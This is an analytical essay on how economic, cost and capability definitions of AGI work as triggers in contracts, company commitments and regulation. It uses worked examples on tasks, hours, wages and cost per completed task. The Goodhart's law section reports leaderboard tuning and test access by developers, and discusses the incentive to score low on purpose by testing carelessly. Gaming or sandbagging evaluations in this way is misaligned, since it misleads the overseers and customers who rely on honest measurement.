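# Economic and capability definitions of AGI in contracts, company commitments and regulation

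## What depends on a definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work, but its exact meaning is disputed. Researchers adopted the term around the turn of the century to distinguish their goal from the "narrow" AI of the day, in which each program did one thing, such as filtering spam. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as the rallying cry of a small, unfashionable community that wanted the field to aim at thinking machines again.

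Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI systems were far away from it, people could point in its general direction without defining it precisely. She argues that this stopped working once systems were inside the cloud. Their abilities are "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so one system can meet some people's definition of AGI while falling well short of others'. If abilities had risen evenly, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

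When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI does little harm in conversation, but it became a problem when money and duties came to depend on the term. For years Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces the history of that clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that leaders of both companies had publicly called AGI a "pointless" or "nonsensical" term while their largest agreement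 depended on it. AI companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that particular model capabilities require. Governments mostly write about "general-purpose AI", a related term for models with many uses, and they often leave it undefined. In the twenty jurisdictions that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers, 58 percent of the instruments set provisions for general-purpose AI without defining it. Only five of the twenty binding instruments contain a definition.

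### Four kinds of definition

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions for 69 terms. When drafting a contract or a law, it helps to sort these definitions by what someone would have to observe to apply them.

A labour-substitution definition depends on how much human work AI could do at least as well as people. The best-known example, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A cost-based definition also requires AI to do the work for no more than a human would cost. For example, one survey asked AI researchers when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

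A money threshold is a condition stated as profit, revenue or economic growth. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wrote one into their agreement, set at about $100 billion in returns to early investors, which gave The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* its title. A capability definition depends on performance in tests of ability, whether or not anyone uses the system. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one in 2025, adapting the test batteries that psychologists use on people and taking a well-educated adult as the standard. They scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent.

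The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on psychological test batteries or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under the economic definitions, because nobody had supplied evidence that AI could take over the work. One author did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show where AI stands now. They do show that people could know everything about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones concludes that whoever sets the definition also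 determines when people can say AGI has arrived, and therefore when rights and duties change.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger is a condition in a contract, promise or law that changes someone's rights or duties when it is met. It has four parts: the condition itself, the measure used as a proxy for it, the person or body that decides whether the condition has been met, and the consequence.

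An invented contract shows why the condition, the measure, the choice of who decides and the consequence each matter. Alder, an AI developer, licenses a system to Birch, an insurer, for $1 million a year. The condition is that the system can do the work of Birch's claims handlers, and the consequence is that the fee doubles. The measure is whether the system correctly settles at least 90 of a sample of 100 routine claims from the previous year. An outside auditor decides. The auditor runs the test, and the system settles 93 claims correctly.

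Suppose also that the system costs $12 per claim, including failed attempts and human checking, while a human handler costs $10. Suppose too that it settles only 71 of 100 claims correctly on a sample that includes disputed claims, where a handler would have to phone people and judge their stories. In the table, one part of the contract changes at a time and the system stays the same.

| Part changed | New version | Outcome |
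|---|---|---|
| None | As agreed | The system passes with 93 and the fee doubles |
| Condition | The system must also cost no more per claim than a handler | $12 against $10, so the fee stays at $1 million |
| Measure | The sample includes disputed claims | The system fails with 71 and the fee stays at $1 million |
| Decider | Alder runs the test and declares the result | The fee doubles as soon as Alder gets one passing run, perhaps months earlier |
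| Consequence | Alder must stop selling the system until a safety review ends | The same 93 now costs Alder money, and Alder has a reason to put off the test |

Drafters easily confuse the condition with the measure used to test for it. Birch cares whether it could run its claims department on the system, but the auditor counts correct answers on a sample. The parties may disagree when the two give different results, and that is when it matters most who decides. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract's rule on who decides in October 2025, when they gave an independent panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

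People tend to overlook the last row of the table, where the system, the sample and the auditor are unchanged but the party that wanted a pass now wants a fail. Nobody can therefore judge whether a measure is safe from manipulation without knowing what happens when the system passes.

### Early and late triggers

A trigger can be early, firing before the event it stands for, or late, firing after it. If the event is AI becoming able to run the claims department, the sample of routine claims is an early trigger, because the system passes while it still fails on disputes. A cost condition could easily be a late one, because a system might master every kind of claim and remain too expensive for another two years.

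How much it matters if a trigger fires too early or too late depends on what it triggers. If Birch's fee doubles six months too soon, Birch overpays by $500,000 and can ask for the money back. If a safety review starts six months late, the harm it was meant to prevent may already have happened, and it can't be reversed the way an overpayment can.

A little arithmetic makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, given what the measure shows, that the event has happened. Let *E* be the loss from acting when it has not, and *L* the loss from failing to act when it has. Acting has the lower expected loss when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, which is the same as

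*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If reacting too late to AGI would cause 99 times as much loss as reacting too early, action is justified once the probability that AGI has been reached passes 1 percent. If reacting too early would cause 99 times as much loss, the threshold is 99 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify a safety review today even if a transfer of property rights would not be justified for years, which is a reason to doubt that one definition of AGI could serve for both.

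*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar division by different reasoning. It recommends tying security measures to demonstrated capability, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. It says policies on retraining and unemployment can wait for visible effects in the labour market, although governments would have to set up the systems to run them beforehand.

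*E* and *L* are hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues argue against assuming that early action does little harm, because premature regulation can favour large incumbents over start-ups and discourage research in amounts nobody can measure. They also distrust any automatic "trip wires". AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, but none of these milestones alone brought a dramatic change of policy. Their warning is fair for governments, which can reassess as they go, but two companies dividing up property rights have less freedom because they usually need a rule that yields a date.

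### From capability to lost jobs

Economic definitions of AGI refer to "work", which can mean either tasks or jobs. A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice, and a job is a set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. AI can take over many tasks without taking over any whole job.

Several steps separate an AI system being able to do a task from a worker losing a job to it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) distinguishes exposure (AI could affect the task), adoption (a firm uses AI), reassignment (the firm moves the task from a person to the machine) and change in employment. None guarantees the next. Some firms that invested in AI later employed more people because their sales grew. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures adoption from the files that programmers use to configure AI agents. Drawing on earlier work, it argues that AI is used less widely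 in practice, and in different places, than measures of capability imply.

Much of the public debate relies on figures for the first step alone. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19 percent had at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading these numbers as forecasts of job losses. They cover only the tasks on an American list that a model from early 2023 could have helped with. They are also unstable. When other researchers used three newer models to apply the same scoring rules, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

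The usual way to combine tasks into jobs is to average exposure to AI over the tasks in an occupation, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) summarises why critics think this misleads. If AI can do nine of a job's ten equally long tasks, the average is 90 percent. But if the tasks form a chain and the tenth is signing off the result, no work can be finished without a person. The employer might keep everyone and handle far more cases, or keep one worker in ten, depending on how much extra work customers want. Wages may depend more on how much expertise the tenth task needs than on the other nine. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, likewise expects firms to reshape many jobs around the tasks that people still do better.

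Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned above, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that labour would be fully automated by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from what respondents picture when they read each question.

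The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a task and firms using it for that task. Such lags have varied in length. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. They also note that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, though trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory. Whatever its length, the lag means that triggers based on different definitions of AGI can be met at different times. A test of ability can be met in the laboratory, but a condition on adoption can be met only after firms buy the technology, and a condition on lost jobs is met last.

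### Goodhart's law

Even a measure that closely tracks the condition it is meant to measure may stop doing so once something depends on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since generalised it into Goodhart's law: a measure stops working well when people use it as a target. In 2020 the British government set itself a target of 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day. It first counted tests carried out and later counted the capacity to carry them out, and when it announced success, the number of useful tests was far lower than the number it reported.

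AI developers already have reasons to tailor their models to tests, because high scores attract customers and investors. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and entered it on a public leaderboard, but released a substantially different model to the public. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Outsiders cannot tell what o3's score means because of this access, though the access does not prove misuse.

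Companies can also manipulate measures of revenue and cost. They can book revenue earlier or later, or sell a service below cost to make AI look cheaper than a human. But a developer that would lose rights or have to halt sales if its system qualified as AGI benefits from a low score, which it can get by testing the system carelessly or splitting a product in two.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that evaluators outside the companies keep some questions secret and replace the rest often, since leading tests tend to saturate within two years of release. A regulator that can revise its own rules could do this. It is harder in a contract, because the parties choose the measure when they sign, and whichever party benefits from the old test can refuse a new one.

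## AGI as the ability to do most paid work

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and does not mention work. The Charter is a statement of principles, including a promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI first, and it contains no list of work, no standard of comparison and no method of counting. Anyone who makes a payment or duty depend on the Charter's definition has to fill these gaps, and their choices can determine whether the definition is met.

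### The wording, term by term

*The substitution of labor* calls a system automated if it carries out a task by rules that people set beforehand, and autonomous if it reaches a goal without such rules. Today's AI agents are all autonomous in that sense, so a definition that requires "highly autonomous" systems needs a number for "highly". Suppose an insurer's staff spend 50 hours on 100 claims, with 20 minutes on each of 90 easy claims and two hours on each of ten hard ones. An AI system then settles the easy claims alone and passes the hard ones to a person. It is 90 percent autonomous if measured by claims, but 60 percent if measured by the human hours it saves.

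The word "humans" does not specify whom an AI system must outperform. It could mean the average adult, the typical member of an occupation, or the best member. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so an AI system that drafts better contracts than the average adult may still not meet a professional standard. Sarma and colleagues cite an older definition under which machines must do most professions "at least as well as a typical human", which is an easier standard than outperforming an expert.

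Definitions that compare AI with human workers also depend on which tools the workers may use. Aguilera Briones counts "conditions of access and effort" among the parameters that such definitions leave hidden, and this has become a practical difficulty now that many people use AI at work. A worker with access to an AI system can submit its answer unchanged whenever she cannot improve on it, so in principle the system alone might never outperform the worker using it. If the comparison worker may use the newest AI, perhaps no AI would ever meet the condition.

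"Economically valuable work" most naturally means paid work. But unpaid cooking, cleaning and looking after relatives also have economic value, and they become paid work when a household hires someone to do them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that defining AGI by economic value assumes that other kinds of work are worth less, which is a value judgement rather than a technical one. The paper makes the same point about leaving out physical tasks.

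The Charter doesn't mention physical work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes clearer wording from two other companies. Google DeepMind refers to "most cognitive tasks", which excludes physical work, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as matching people "at all tasks", which includes it. Including physical work can raise the threshold a lot. Suppose it makes up 40 percent of paid hours and AI can do none of it. To do more than half of all paid hours, AI would have to do more than five-sixths of the non-physical hours. If the definition covers only non-physical work, AI would have to do just over half of those hours, or just over 30 percent of the total.

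*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that the definition also does not explicitly require generality. The Charter uses the plural "systems", so on a literal reading, a thousand specialised programs, one for invoices and another for X-rays, would be AGI if together they outperformed people at most paid work, even if none of them could learn a second job. OpenAI probably did not mean this, since the "general" in AGI would then add nothing, but a party that stood to gain from the literal reading could argue for it.

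### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of measuring AI by jobs is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". He would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines", according to a passage reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*. "Acceptably" is a lower bar than the Charter's "outperform", because an employer can accept work that is somewhat worse than a person's. Nilsson set no fraction at which AI would count as human-level.

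Nilsson (2008) took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500, and showed students a sample of 22 in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. Eight are plainly physical, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. A system without a body could at best do the other fourteen, which is most of the sample. But if tour guides, security guards and shop assistants also have to be there in person, it could do at most eleven, which is exactly half. Whether such a system could do "most" of these jobs therefore depends on whether those three count as physical. Nilsson would have objected to leaving out the physical jobs. He expected colleagues to say that nobody would ever automate all the jobs on the list, and his answer was that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too.

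Nilsson first wrote that programs must be able to perform the jobs, and later clarified that it did not matter whether anyone had automated them. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests running the test by fixing a list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a lorry licence. MIRI admits that this is a little unfair to the machine, since probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams.

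Exams make the test practical, but they are also its weak point. Ernest Davis, in a contribution published by the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when a machine takes them, because they are designed for test-takers who share the basic features of human intelligence. A lorry driver who passes the driving exam can almost certainly also notice a strange smell from the load, so the exam doesn't test for it. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes something closer to a trial period. Over several days, a judge trains the system in a remote job, such as answering calls, then has it do the work and gives it feedback. The system passes if it does as well as a skilled human. This test is more convincing but much slower. At three days a job, Nilsson's full list would take a judge 4,500 days, so in practice someone would have to choose a sample.

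Nilsson differed from the Charter's literal wording on generality. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) quotes him arguing against "building special-purpose systems" and for a single kind of system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans can do. He saw the automation of most paid tasks as a consequence of human-level AI, but a machine might also automate those tasks by other means.

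### Tasks and occupations in the expert surveys

The 2023 survey described earlier, which found a 69-year gap between the forecast dates for every task and for all labour, was the third by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The group repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the exact wording of the two questions.

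One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when the same is true of every occupation. The older "typical human" definition is also called "high-level machine intelligence". Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent.

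| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The surveys assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap. But the questions differed in more than one word. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume no major disruption to science. The people forecasting occupations had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have forecast adoption despite being told not to.

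*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, examines what these explanations imply. If physical work accounts for the gap, researchers expect robotics to need over 50 more years, with AI's help, to match the human hand. If adoption accounts for it, they expect employers to keep hiring people for half a century to do jobs that machines do better and more cheaply. It seems unlikely that most respondents believed either. The author's best guess is that people think of tasks as narrow and well specified, but of occupations as including broad, unwritten responsibilities. The examples may have strengthened that impression, because respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any of the sample tasks.

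No experiment has separated these explanations. The answers were unstable, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view on occupations. Between 2016 and 2023, the date for every task only moved earlier, by 14 years in total, while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The form of the question also had a large effect. In 2023, people who estimated probabilities for given years put machines that could do every task 34 years away, while people who estimated years for given probabilities put them 17 years away. The forecasts predate three years of fast progress and are a poor guide to when AI will reach either milestone. For someone drafting a contract, the gap between the task and occupation dates is more useful than the dates themselves, because the parties could misunderstand each other just as badly.

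The forecast date for AGI also depends on what share of work counts as "most". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 how much of the work "that humans are currently paid to do" machines could feasibly take over. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent within five years and 60 percent within ten. Respondents gave even odds that the share would reach 90 percent in 25 years and 99 percent in 50. These forecasts put the milestone between 2023 and 2028 if "most" means more than half, in 2043 if it means 90 percent and in 2068 if it means 99 percent.

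The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much more careful definition in a survey in April and May 2026. It requires a commercially available system to exceed the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. This definition settles most of what the Charter leaves open, but it sets a far higher bar than the Charter's "most".

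### Counting "most"

Suppose an economy consists of 100 hours of work. AI outperforms people in 55 of those hours, for which employers pay $20 an hour, but not in the other 45, for which they pay $60 an hour. The 55 hours account for $1,100 of the $3,800 total wage bill, so AI's wage-bill share (the part of all wages that goes to work it can do) is about 29 percent. AI can therefore do most of the work when it is measured by hours, but well under half when it is measured by wages.

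The work can also be counted by task or by person. If the cheaper work comes in half-hour tasks and the more expensive work in three-hour tasks, there are 110 cheaper tasks and 15 more expensive ones. If five people share all the work equally, each does 11 hours of the cheaper work and 9 hours of the more expensive work.

| What is counted | AI outperforms people in | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 110 of 125 | 88% |
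| Hours | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Wages | $1,100 of $3,800 | 29% |
| Whole jobs | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The relation between hours and wages has a simple form. Let *h* be the share of hours in which AI outperforms people, *a* the hourly wage for that work and *b* the hourly wage for the rest. The wage-bill share is

*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*),

which exceeds one half only when *h* / (1 − *h*) is greater than *b* / *a*. In the example *b* is three times *a*, so AI would need to outperform people in more than 75 of the 100 hours.

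The Charter's wording supports counting either hours or wages. "Most work" suggests hours, but "economically valuable" suggests that an hour of surgery should count for more than an hour of filing. A government worried about how many people AI might displace should probably count hours, while two companies dividing future income have more reason to count wages. Wages are harder to count than the example implies, because employers pay for whole jobs rather than separate tasks. If a lawyer who earns $60 an hour spends half the day filing, someone has to decide whether an hour of her filing is worth $60 or the $20 a clerk would get for it.

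### The moving denominator

Once AI can do a kind of work well, the price of that work tends to fall. Suppose the 55 hours fall from $20 to $2 an hour and nothing else changes. They are now worth $110 out of $2,810, so AI's share of the value has fallen from 29 percent to about 4 percent, even though its abilities haven't changed. The ratio of *b* to *a* is now 30, so AI would have to outperform people in about 97 of the 100 hours before it could do most of the work by value.

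If a contract measures the value of work at current prices, a system could qualify as AGI before it goes on sale and stop qualifying afterwards. Suppose there are 100 hours of paid work, 80 at $20 an hour and 20 at $60, and AI outperforms people only in the 80. Those 80 hours make up 57 percent of the total value. If their price falls to $2 an hour once the system is on sale, their share drops to 12 percent.

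How far the share falls depends on how customers respond to the lower price. If they buy ten times as much of the work at a tenth of the price, spending on it returns to $1,100 and the share to 29 percent. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises three effects of automation distinguished by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines take over tasks that people did (displacement), but demand for labour rises through higher productivity and the creation of new tasks (reinstatement). David Autor's *Why Are there Still So Many Jobs* adds that automation raises the value of the tasks that only people can supply. If the wage for the remaining 45 hours rose from $60 to $90 and customers bought no more of the automated work than before, that work would make up less than 3 percent of the total.

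Farming shows how far this can go. In 1900, as Autor reports, 41 percent of American workers worked in agriculture, and by 2000 only 2 percent did, mostly because of new technology such as automated machinery. Americans did not stop eating. The work simply shrank as a part of what people did for a living, while most of them moved to other jobs. Someone who weighted work by the jobs of 1900 would count farm machinery as having taken over a large part of the economy. By the jobs of 2000, the same machinery affects almost nothing. (Tractors of that period had drivers, so they would have failed the Charter's requirement of autonomy in any case.)

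If a definition counts only work that people are still paid to do, AI may never be able to do most of it for long, because each task AI takes over stops counting. AI could take over a third of the remaining work every decade without ever being able to do half of what remained at any one time.

The measure would track AI's ability again if it always used the work, hours and wages of a fixed base year, such as 2025. In the example, the wage-bill share would then stay at 29 percent when the price falls to $2. If AI learned to do another 20 of the higher-paid hours, the share would rise to 61 percent, compared with 9 percent at current prices.

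A list of work fixed to a base year leaves out new kinds of work. Suppose AI can do 70 percent of the work of 2025 by 2045, but by then people spend most of their time on paid work that didn't exist in 2025 and that AI does badly. AI could then do most work according to the 2025 list, but not in any ordinary sense of the phrase. Old lists also become hard to test. An examiner using a list from 1900, for example, would need to find skilled makers of buggy whips to compare with the AI. A base year is probably good enough for a contract that runs for five or ten years. A law that might stand for 30 years would need some way to add new work to the list, but unless the law also specifies how, this would bring back the problem the base year was meant to solve.

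### Ability, exposure and replacement

The Charter defines AGI by ability, so a system that outperforms people qualifies even if nobody uses it. Ability differs from both exposure and actual replacement. For example, out of 100 hours of work, AI might be able to speed up 80 (exposure) and outperform people in 55 (ability), but have replaced people in only ten.

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the gap between the last two figures. In its model, the share of tasks that AI could technically take over is a ceiling on adoption, and it rises as AI becomes more capable. Firms move towards the ceiling gradually, and they have a reason to speed up once a machine costs no more than a worker. How long adoption lags therefore depends partly on costs and obstacles that have little to do with the AI.

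A system's ability to do a job is hard to judge. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning experts which of about 70 occupations were "fully automatable". The experts' choices included accountants, loan officers and judicial law clerks. Bessen and colleagues (2020) point out that people still did all three jobs seven years later, and they doubt that the experts were right. But people would also still have been doing these jobs if the technology worked and was adopted slowly. This is a good reason for a contract to rely on tests in which systems do the work rather than on a panel's opinion of what they could do.

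Exposure estimates are an even weaker substitute. Under Eloundou and colleagues' rule, a task can count as exposed even if a person still does half of it, which falls short of "highly autonomous". Other researchers use "exposure" to mean different things. According to Ruan's review, one group links AI progress to the abilities that occupations require, and another study looks for overlap between patents and job tasks.

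Studies of employment support the earlier warning against reading exposure scores as forecasts of job losses. Ruan cites a European study in which employment grew in occupations more exposed to AI, and an American one in which areas that adopted more AI lost jobs. In a third, workers took up chatbots quickly, but their earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years. These studies cover different periods and technologies, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to treat a stable job market as evidence that AI can't replace people.

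### How to game the definition, and how to draft against it

A party to a contract can influence whether AI counts as AGI by changing the list of work. If the contract counts tasks, a party that wants AI to qualify can divide the work AI does well into small tasks, as in the table above, where AI could do 88 percent of the tasks but only 55 percent of the hours. A party that wants the opposite result can add work that only a human can do by definition, such as jury service. Drafters can prevent both by adopting an official occupational list that existed before the negotiations, counting hours or wages, and excluding work that requires a human by definition, as Grace and colleagues did. Someone independent should then choose the sample of tasks at random, after the developer has submitted a final version of the system. Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover only selected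 kinds of work, so their scores don't measure the share of all paid work that AI can do.

The choice of weights can affect the result more than advances in AI do. Besides choosing hours or wages, a party could choose which country's work to count. Farm work makes up a much larger share of working hours worldwide than in the United States, so a system that works only on a computer can do a smaller share of the world's hours than of America's. The contract should name the country and the source of the wage data. It could also use both the hours count and the wage count. The system in the example qualifies if passing either count is enough, but not if it must pass both. Requiring only one suits a safety review, where delay is the greater danger, and requiring both suits a permanent transfer of rights.

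A tester can easily manipulate a comparison with human workers because nobody outside the test sees them. Suppose a system scores 70 on a set of accounting tasks on which the median accountant scores 65 and the 90th-percentile accountant scores 85. Whether the system outscores the accountants depends on whom the tester recruits, and a tester who pays little and allows an hour for a three-hour task can push even good accountants below 70. The contract should state the workers' percentile and required experience, the time allowed and the tools they may use, including which AI systems. It should also require good pay for good work and graders who do not know which answers came from the system.

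The parties should fix the base year when they sign the agreement. A developer that can still choose the year after seeing its system's results will look for one in which the work that AI does well took up more hours or earned higher wages. If the agreement is to last long enough for new occupations to matter, the parties can schedule an independent review of the list of occupations, say every five years, and test the same system against the old and new lists. If the system passes only one of them, the parties will know that the result changed because of the list and not because of a change in the AI.

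Even a carefully drafted definition can be easy for one party to exploit. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to do 90 percent of the tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. If there were 500 such occupations, a system that could do all the tasks in 499 of them and 89 percent of the tasks in the last would not qualify. This does little harm in a survey, but under a contract, a company that wanted to avoid a finding of AGI would need to find only one occupation below the threshold. A threshold such as 95 percent of the base-year wage bill would be nearly as demanding, and no single small occupation could keep a system from meeting it.

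## AGI as work done more cheaply than by people

An AI system that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer but costs three times as much will not replace many lawyers. A definition based only on ability does not account for this difference in cost. Other definitions include a cost condition, such as the Grace surveys' "more cheaply" or the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of automation, uses an exact version of the cost test. It counts a task as worth automating if an AI system could do it as accurately as an employer requires of a person, and for less than the cost of the person's labour. It then calculates the share of wages that goes to tasks that pass. A definition of AGI could require that such tasks make up, say, more than half of the wage bill. This definition would be stricter than OpenAI's Charter about cost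 but more lenient about quality, since AI would only have to match people.

### Price, running cost and full cost

"Costs less" can refer to the price a customer pays the provider, or to the running cost, which is what the provider spends on chips and electricity to do the work. It can also refer to the full cost, which includes training the model, fitting it into the customer's business, checking its output and paying for its mistakes.

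The price of AI work can differ widely from what it costs the provider to run. The investment firm a16z advises AI companies to base the price on what the work is worth to the customer, and to calculate the delivery cost separately, including retries and failed runs. A provider might charge $20 for an attempt that costs it $5 or, to win customers, charge $20 for one that costs it $60. Customers decide today based on the price, but a price below running cost lasts only as long as someone covers the loss.

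Fitting an AI system into a business can cost far more than the computing it uses or the wages it saves. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery that might use a camera and an AI system to spot spoiled ingredients. Checking food takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 a year each could save about $14,000 a year. The study estimates that a custom system would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain, plus 34 cents for each hour of computing. The savings would cover only about 6 percent of the maintenance. A bakery would need more than 200 bakers to justify the engineering costs over the five years the study expects a system to last.

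Whether to include training depends on the question. A firm choosing whether to use an existing model can ignore what it cost to train, because that money is already spent. But a provider that never earns it back may not be able to train the next model, so anyone asking whether AI can replace labour permanently should spread the cost of training over all the tasks the model will do. (Laws that count training cost use it for something else, as a sign of how capable a model might be.)

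### Cost per completed task

Let *a* be the cost of one AI attempt at a task, *v* the cost of checking the result and *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds. On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get one success, and each attempt has to be paid for and checked. The cost per completed task is therefore

(*a* + *v*) / *p*.

Suppose a person does a task for $300. An AI attempt costs $20 and succeeds half the time. If checking each attempt costs $30, the AI costs $50 / 0.5, or $100, per completed task, which is much less than the person. If checking costs $150, the AI costs $170 / 0.5, or $340, which is more than the person, even though the model and its price haven't changed. The AI and the person cost the same when checking costs $130. If checking costs $150, no cut in the AI's price could make it cheaper than the person, because even a free AI would cost $300 per completed task.

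One-off costs also count. If fitting the system into the business costs $1 million, the cost per task rises by $1 million divided by the number of tasks the firm will complete with it. If checking costs $30 per task, the firm needs more than 5,000 tasks before the AI costs less than $300 per task.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without the checking cost. It divides the cost of a model's attempt by the chance that the answer is correct, and compares the result with the cost of hiring an expert. Leaving out checking makes sense on a benchmark, where the researchers already have the right answers, but a business using the AI would not have them and would need to include the cost of checking.

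The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that a second try has the same chance of success as the first, but this is often false. Suppose the AI always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Its success rate is still 50 percent, but a firm that kept retrying would never finish the tasks the AI fails. It would do better to try the AI once on each task and give the failures to a person. With $30 of checking, this costs $50 plus half of $300, or $200 per task on average, which is twice the formula's $100 but still less than $300. In general, trying the AI once saves money exactly when (*a* + *v*) / *p* is less than the cost of the person, so the formula correctly shows whether to use the AI even when it overstates the savings. A definition of AGI would still have to specify whether AI "does" this work, since people complete half of the tasks.

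The formula also works only if checking is reliable. Suppose the $30 check misses one bad result in ten. The firm spends $5,000 on 100 attempts and accepts 50 good results and 5 bad ones. That is about $91 per accepted result, so the missed errors make the AI look cheaper. But if each bad result later costs $2,500 to fix, that adds $227 per accepted result, bringing the total to $318, more than the person would have cost.

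People make mistakes too, so the cost of checking the person's work should be added to the $300. If that were also $150, the person would cost $450 and the AI, at $340, would be cheaper again. Firms often check an experienced employee's work less closely because they know her record and can hold her responsible. They might also check an AI system less closely once it has a long record, which would lower its cost without any change in its ability.

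### Brockman on price per task

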